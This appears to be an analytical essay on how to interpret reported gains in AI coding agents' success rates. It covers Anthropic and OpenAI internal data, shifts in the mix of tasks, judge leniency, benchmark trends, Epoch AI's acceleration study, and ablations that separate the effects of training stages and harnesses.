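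To reach 76% with May's mix, the model has to improve too, for example to 50% on the hard tasks and 87% on the easy ones. How much of the 50-point rise is due to the model's improvement depends on which month's mix is used for the comparison. With November's mix in both months, the rate would have risen from 26% to 54%, a gain of 28 points. With May's mix in both months, it would have risen from 62% to 76%, a gain of 14. Both figures are correct, and they differ because this model improved more on hard tasks, which were far more common in November.

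A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a gain. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, and 30% of its tasks are hard, so its average is 62%. It then improves to 40% on the hard tasks and 90% on the easy ones. If its users respond by giving it more difficult work, so that 56% of the tasks are hard, its average stays at 62%.

Anthropic's four classes partly control for changes in the mix of tasks, because more trivial tasks can't raise the rate for open-ended problems. But the tasks within a class can still change, perhaps because engineers trust the model more. An engineer who used to spell out every step of a job may now just write "find out why this is slow". The session then looks like an open-ended problem, even though the job is no harder than before.

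The work at Anthropic changed. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff used Claude for things they would otherwise not have done, such as building exploratory tools and cleaning up old problems. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of API errors. Many similar fixes would raise the average pass rate if Claude is good at them, though Anthropic doesn't say which difficulty class the fixes fell into.

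OpenAI's data suggest that the 20% and 80% in the example are plausible. In OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, the success rates of agents working without help on its researchers' tasks were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives a rate of 72% for answering technical questions.

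The mix at OpenAI also seems to have shifted toward tasks that agents do well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, says that the company's researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code in January. All kinds of use had grown by August, with especially notable growth in technical help and monitoring, where the agents do best. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

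Still, the mix of tasks would have to change drastically to raise the success rate by 50 points by itself. If some tasks are easier and the rest harder, the average rises by the share of tasks that switches from harder to easier, multiplied by the difference between the two success rates. With a difference of 60 points, 83% of all tasks would have to switch.

### How much depends on the user

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how much users contribute, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

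A Claude model rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow.

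The strictest measure in the study is verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices reached it in 15% of their sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices also gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad user occupation group.

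So even if every user had turned from a novice into an expert, verified success would have risen by only about 18 points. Anthropic's engineers were presumably not novices in November, and the gain from intermediate to expert is at most five points. Growing expertise is therefore a weak explanation for a 50-point rise.

However, the study measures how well people know their subject, not how practised they are at directing an agent, and Anthropic's staff had six months of heavy practice. The expertise ratings also aren't fully independent of the outcome. If Claude misunderstands a good request and then responds as if the user was wrong, the user may be rated less expert and the session less successful.

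The study also shows how quickly the mix of tasks can change. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The fall in debugging might mean that Claude was leaving fewer bugs, but the share would also fall if people used Claude more for other tasks.

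About 17% of sessions moved from one kind of work to another. If success rates differed by 60 points between the kinds that shrank and those that grew, this shift would change the average by only about 10 points. Success rates rose for both software professionals and others. The estimated value of an average task, based on freelance marketplace prices, rose by 27%. More valuable tasks aren't necessarily harder, but this doesn't look like a shift towards trivial work. If Anthropic's staff behaved like its customers, the change in their tasks may have hidden part of the gain rather than inflated it.

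### Could the judge explain the rise?

Success rates depend heavily on what the judge accepts. In the customer study, sessions by users at intermediate level or above were at least partly successful 91 to 92% of the time, about three times the rate of verified success. A rate of 76% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criterion. Anthropic's criterion for its staff is stricter than partial success but looser than verified success.

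A judge whose error rates stay constant makes a rise look smaller than it is. For example, if the judge wrongly passes 10% of failed sessions and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones, measured rates of 26% and 76% correspond to true rates of 20% and 82.5%.

The judge would exaggerate the rise only if it became more lenient. This could happen even if Anthropic used the same judging model throughout. Newer models may describe their work more convincingly, and users who trust them may check less and so correct less. A bug that appears a week later doesn't count against the session. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions this problem at OpenAI in its account of the November figures, saying that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

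But only a very large increase in the judge's leniency could explain most of the rise. If the judge wrongly passed 10% of failures in November and 50% in May, and wrongly failed 10% of successes in both months, the true success rate would still have risen from 20% to 65%.

### Tests that kept the work fixed

Anthropic also ran two tests in which every model faced the same material. One used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, drawn from sessions at Anthropic between January and March 2026. Each Claude model tested saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

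This comparison gives the models identical work, so a better request or an easier task can't explain the 13-point difference. The difference is about twice its standard error, assuming the two results are independent, so it is probably real. Modest gains like this could add up over the many decisions in an investigation. But the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments where they had gone wrong. On another 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time.

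In the other test, Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Neither test gives a success rate that could show how much of the 50-point rise came from the models, but together they make a small contribution unlikely.

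METR's 11-week outside review of Anthropic's internal research also found faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### OpenAI's record looks less dramatic

OpenAI's September report groups its researchers' tasks by how long a person would need for them. OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out the uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several groups. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes had needed at least one human intervention, so the agents completed fewer than half of the counted tasks of that length unaided.

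In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that progress on real research is much slower than benchmarks suggest. On tasks of under 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. He estimated that, over January to July as a whole, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and found July's results similar to that average.

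That is weaker evidence of a standstill than it sounds, because use of the agents at OpenAI grew steeply during those months. If the average pools all sessions, most of them are recent, and July would resemble the average even if January had been much worse. Naam's later estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google, can't settle this, because the 16 minutes include an allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and OpenAI had changed its method in the meantime.

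For longer tasks, OpenAI's November update shows a clear rise in unaided success:

| Tasks | Period | Start | End | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open-ended | Nov 2025 to May 2026 | 26% | 76% | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, 2 to 4 hours | Mar to Oct 2026 | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, 4 to 8 hours | Mar to Oct 2026 | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

The two companies' records therefore show change in the same direction, and a flat 80% horizon doesn't contradict either of them. That horizon depends on short tasks, so success on long tasks can double without changing it much. The remaining failures on short tasks may come more from unclear requests and broken tools than from the model.

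The levels are harder to reconcile. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended problems is only ten points below that of OpenAI's agents on tasks of under 15 minutes. Part of the reason is probably that open-ended problems aren't always long. An expert may need only ten minutes to find out why a program is slow. Anthropic's judge may also accept more than OpenAI's classifier, although its rule against corrections is strict. Anthropic's models may have improved faster too, but the table can't show this because the periods overlap by only about two months.

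Succeeding in a session also requires much less of Claude than doing research alone. Naam points to a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's AI research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. This is compatible with a 76% success rate in sessions, because there a person has already chosen the problem and decides what to do with the answer.

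Naam complains that Anthropic publishes less detailed data than OpenAI. If Anthropic published the number of open-ended sessions in each month, with success rates by kind of work, outsiders could recalculate May's rate with November's mix of work. Better still, Anthropic could give a sample of November's requests to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, starting from the code as it was then, and have one judge mark both models' results. It couldn't recreate every live incident, and nobody would be there to answer the agents' questions, but both models would face the same work.

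## The late-2025 rise: which changes can be credited

Anthropic's figures begin in November 2025, when many programmers outside the company, including several well-known developers, also noticed a sudden improvement in coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. But tests that kept the tasks and the harness fixed show a more ordinary gain.

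### What developers reported

Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter Pragmatic Engineer, called the two months' releases "the tipping point where AI got really good at generating code" in an early reaction quoted in LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, had been sceptical of agents in October. He later concluded that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In a February post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

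Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and has an obvious interest in its success, wrote in late December that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days, with every line written by Claude Code and Opus 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compares this with Claude's abilities a year earlier, so his post is weak evidence about what changed in November.

Willison accidentally ran the closest thing to an experiment, which he describes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025). He had a preview of Opus 4.5 for a weekend, and it did most of the work on a large revision of his software, with 20 commits across 39 files. When the preview expired with some issues still open, he switched back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He still thought the new model might be better, but he hadn't seen a clear difference in his work. Six weeks later,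 Willison (2026) called Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an inflection point, where models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

These two judgments are compatible. Suppose an agent saves a developer 60 minutes when it succeeds at a certain kind of job and costs 40 minutes of checking and clearing up when it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, delegating the job pays on average when

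$$60p > 40(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > 40\%.$$

If p rises from 35% to 45%, the developer should go from never delegating such jobs to always delegating them. A ten-point gain can therefore greatly change the developer's working day, even though little changes for jobs the old model already handled well.

Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models to a third, from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens, so many people could afford to use its strongest model more often. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Opus 4.5 together with the Claude Code harness. The Christmas holidays probably also gave people time to try new tools. It is unclear which OpenAI model to credit, since Willison's own collection of posts on the subject lists GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2.

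### Tests with the same tasks and harness

Wizwand's *Software Engineering Issue Resolution on SWE-bench 500 (test)*, a tracker of published results, lists GPT-5 at 65.0% and GPT-5.2 at 71.8% with the mini-SWE-agent harness. This gain of 0.32 in log-odds over four months is smaller than the 0.4 to 0.8 that the steady trend in time horizons would have added. The tracker also lists GPT-5 at 71.8% with OpenHands, so changing the harness appears to raise GPT-5's score as much as four months of model development did.

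Vals AI's results for SWE-bench Verified, also from mini-SWE-agent, are similar. The score rose by about seven points (0.37 in log-odds) from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, slightly below the trend for the three and a half months between them. The larger rise in that series came in 2026, with ten points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

But most of those tasks would take a developer less than an hour, and the developers' enthusiasm was mostly about longer work. On the 42 tasks that would take one to four hours, GPT-5 solved about 11 and Opus 4.5 about 17. The improvement looks bigger here, but a difference of six tasks could be due to chance.

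METR's time horizons cover longer tasks. On its original set of tasks, the 50% horizon doubled 2.3 times in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. That is close to the 2.5 doublings implied by the recent trend of tenfold growth a year, and well above the 1.3 implied by the older, slower trend. The agreement with the recent trend is less impressive because the estimate of tenfold growth probably draws on Opus 4.5's result.

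Two other sources of test results can't show whether there was a break. The SWE-bench team ran the current models in one harness in February 2026, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that the companies hadn't reported themselves. This run compares current models fairly, but it would need to include older models to show change over time. SWE-rebench regularly collects new GitHub issues so that models can't have seen them in training. But according to AI Productivity, its February 2026 edition dropped an 80-step limit and removed worked demonstrations, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Within that edition, GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 62.8%, both at medium effort.

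Usage data show no sudden step either. Anthropic tracked how long Claude Code works before it hands control back to the user. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Users choose the tasks, so this isn't a fixed test, and Latent Space reports that the figure dipped when the number of users suddenly doubled in early 2026. According to a summary by AgentLab, success on the most challenging tasks inside Anthropic doubled between August and December 2025, and interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That improvement began well before Opus 4.5, though the tasks may have changed too.

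### Epoch AI's search for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether the pace of AI progress changed over a longer period. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; an index built from several mathematics tests; and one built from WeirdML V2, where models write machine-learning code.

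For the mathematics index, Epoch AI had to put easy and very hard tests on one scale. It assumed that the chance P of model i answering question j correctly follows

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j),$$

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A given gain in ability then adds the same log-odds on a question whether the model rarely or usually gets it right.

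The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted each curve only to data from the earlier AI models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They tested predictions because a flexible curve can always fit past data closely, but it predicts badly if it has fitted noise.

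Three of the measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also did well on single measures, so the precise growth rate is uncertain. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows models only five submissions and no external tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has focused on. But its data also cover only about a year of models before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change in trend reliably.

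Epoch AI found that the trend steepened with the first reasoning models in 2024, more than a year before Opus 4.5. The study didn't test for a second break in November 2025, and would have had little chance of finding one with data only up to April 2026. But the steeper trend since 2024 could explain the developers' reports without a second break. The models may have kept improving quickly and become good enough for many jobs at about the same time, towards the end of 2025.

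Epoch AI doesn't credit the acceleration to reasoning alone. Within a few months, developers began using more computation for each answer, doing more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and having models write out their reasoning before answering. Most models with one of these changes also have the others, so the trend lines don't show how much each contributed. If all three together added ten points, the data would be consistent with reinforcement learning having added all ten or none. The speed-up may also be narrower than "AI capabilities" suggests, because the three measures are heavily weighted toward programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to apply.

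### What can change between two releases

The same problem affects any two successive models. At least five things may differ:

- Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The developer may train a larger model, use newer or better data, or leave this stage unchanged.
- Post-training, which includes imitation of good solutions and reinforcement learning. The developer can change the tasks, the environments where the model practises, the rewards and the amount of training.
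- Reasoning effort. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort level on FrontierCode and reported the level with the best average. Two scores in their table may therefore come from different settings.
- Context handling in long runs.
- The harness, as with Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

Outsiders learn much more about the finished product than about how the developer made it. On release day, Willison could list Opus 4.5's price, context of 200,000 tokens, output limit and default effort. He could also list its knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge is reliable, as March 2025, compared with January for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 had therefore probably seen newer text, but a later cutoff doesn't show whether Anthropic pretrained a new model or continued training an old one. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* also distinguishes new versions of a model from entirely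 new pretraining runs, and relies on San Francisco rumours for news of new runs. Companies seldom publish a frontier model's score from before reinforcement learning, which outsiders would need to work out how much that stage added.

### T1: scores after each stage of training

Researchers can publish such scores for an open model. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Tencent to work in a command line and tested it after each stage of training in the same harness, Terminus-2. They started from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, the model learned to imitate selected solutions. It then practised on up to 15,000 artificial tasks and was rewarded according to how many of each task's checks it passed. A second network, the critic, predicted the reward, and training reinforced actions that led to better results than predicted.

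| Test | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, 100 tasks | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, 46 tasks, partial credit | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, reinforcement learning added 14.6 of the 20.2 points gained, or 72%. Each training step took about an hour and the best score came at step 110, so this stage took less than five days. A developer could fit it between two releases. But the 72% doesn't hold even on the other two tests, where reinforcement learning contributed 54% and 48% of the gain.

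The 14.6-point gain is probably a little too high. The researchers tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten steps and reported the best result, which favours a lucky score. From step 20 to step 60, the score stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%, only six to eight points above the supervised model. The gain of almost ten points on Terminal-Bench Hard is good evidence that most of the improvement is real, provided the researchers didn't use that test to choose which version to report.

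Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came on medium-difficulty tasks, where the pass rate rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%. The trained agent also averaged 94 turns per task, compared with 32 for the supervised model. Yang and colleagues give the turn limit as 60 in one place and 500 in another, but with an average of 94, it could not have been 60 in these runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using more of the available turns, and comparing the models at an equal number of turns would show how much.

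The experiment shows the effect of each training stage, but not of the individual changes within a stage. An earlier run that rewarded only complete solutions reached 47.2%, below the supervised model. Its lower score can't be attributed to the lack of partial rewards alone, because that run also used different tasks, a different starting model and less careful methods for keeping training consistent. The paper reports no experiment that varies only the reward. In another run, a mistake in the context settings made 98.3% of the agent's attempts at a full summary fail. The agent repeated finished work, and its average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. If one release had a bug like this and the next fixed it, the fix would look to outsiders like an improvement in the model.

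T1 shows that further post-training can raise a score by ten points or more with the same pretraining and the same harness. This makes it more plausible that post-training explains the gains of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI achieved them this way in 2025. Their models had presumably been through a lot of reinforcement learning already, and another round might add less. Even the Qwen model had probably had some post-training, since it has a thinking mode. The researchers switched that mode off for the tests; with it on, the starting score might have been higher and the gain smaller. T1 was also trained in Terminus-2, the harness used for the test. It beat Opus 4.6 in that harness by 64.0% to 63.8%, but Opus 4.6 scored 70.1% in Claude Code.

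### A flat total with changes underneath

Even when researchers change only one thing, the total score can hide its effect. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 59,000 recorded runs by a stronger model. They varied only how much of each run it imitated, from about the first 4,000 tokens to the first 16,000. Each version attempted every task in an early edition of Terminal-Bench eight times.

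The number of successful attempts rose from 78 to 97 and then 111 as the limit went from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 12,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the number was 110, because gains and losses on individual tasks nearly cancelled out. Of the 34 tasks that at least one version could solve, 11 gained a total of 18 successes, 13 lost a total of 19, and 10 stayed the same. Successes rose from three to seven out of eight on a task that requires repairing a broken Fortran build, and fell from seven to three on a task about a Git workflow.

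Dang and colleagues think that longer examples taught the agent to persist after errors, which helped it recover on some tasks and made it spoil working solutions on others. This is plausible, but the counts for each task are weak evidence for it. Only those two tasks changed by more than two successes. If two equally good models each attempt a task eight times and succeed ten times in total, the split will be at least as uneven as seven to three about 12% of the time, so a couple of such splits among 34 tasks are unsurprising. Some of the 11 improvements and 13 losses must be noise, and perhaps most are.

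The same study shows why it helps to add one ingredient at a time. In its two-stage method, the model trains first on the opening 8,000 tokens of every run, then on longer stretches of selected runs to which it already assigns high probability. With the best selection, this method raised successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. Most of the gain seems to come from the two-stage schedule, which also includes more training, because two-stage training on all the eligible longer runs, with no selection, gave 123. The difference of three is about as large as the variation between evaluations. The 123 needs some caution, since the table's caption describes only the one-stage and selected results as measured.

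### Comparisons that could identify the cause

To find out whether late 2025 broke from the earlier trend, a tester could run six or eight older models under the same conditions as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, fit a trend to the older models' scores, and check whether the two newer models scored higher than that trend predicts. Comparing one old model with one new one isn't enough, because any two points fit a straight line.

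If they did, the next step would be to separate the model from the harness, by running the old and new models in both the old and new harness. Suppose the results were:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 45% | 70% |

The total rise is 30 points. The new model adds five points in the old harness and 20 in the new one, so 15 points come from combining the new model with the new harness. A tester who ran only the old model in the old harness and the new model in the new harness could mistakenly credit all 30 points to either change.

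The limits on each run need similar care, because models differ in how much they gain from more time. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores and then drew apart. In the paper's formula for how scores rise, each doubling of computation multiplies the odds of the score by $2^{\kappa}$, where κ depends on the model and the kind of task. Two models that both start at 40%, one with κ = 0.2 and the other with κ = 0.6, would reach 50% and 70% after three doublings. Measuring scores at several budgets would show both the equal start and the later 20-point gap, which a short test alone would miss.

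Results for each task matter too, because models with equal totals can solve different tasks. On Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved exactly 33 tasks, or 34.7%. All three solved 13 of the same tasks, and at least one of them solved 55. On average, any two of the models shared 19 solved tasks, and each solved 14 that the other missed. Luck in single attempts may explain some of these differences.

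Independent testers could do all of this for models that are still available. Only the developers have the intermediate versions needed to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Anthropic, for example, could take the pretrained models behind Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, apply each model's post-training to each pretrained model, and test the four resulting models in the same harness. It could publish the scores without releasing any of the models.
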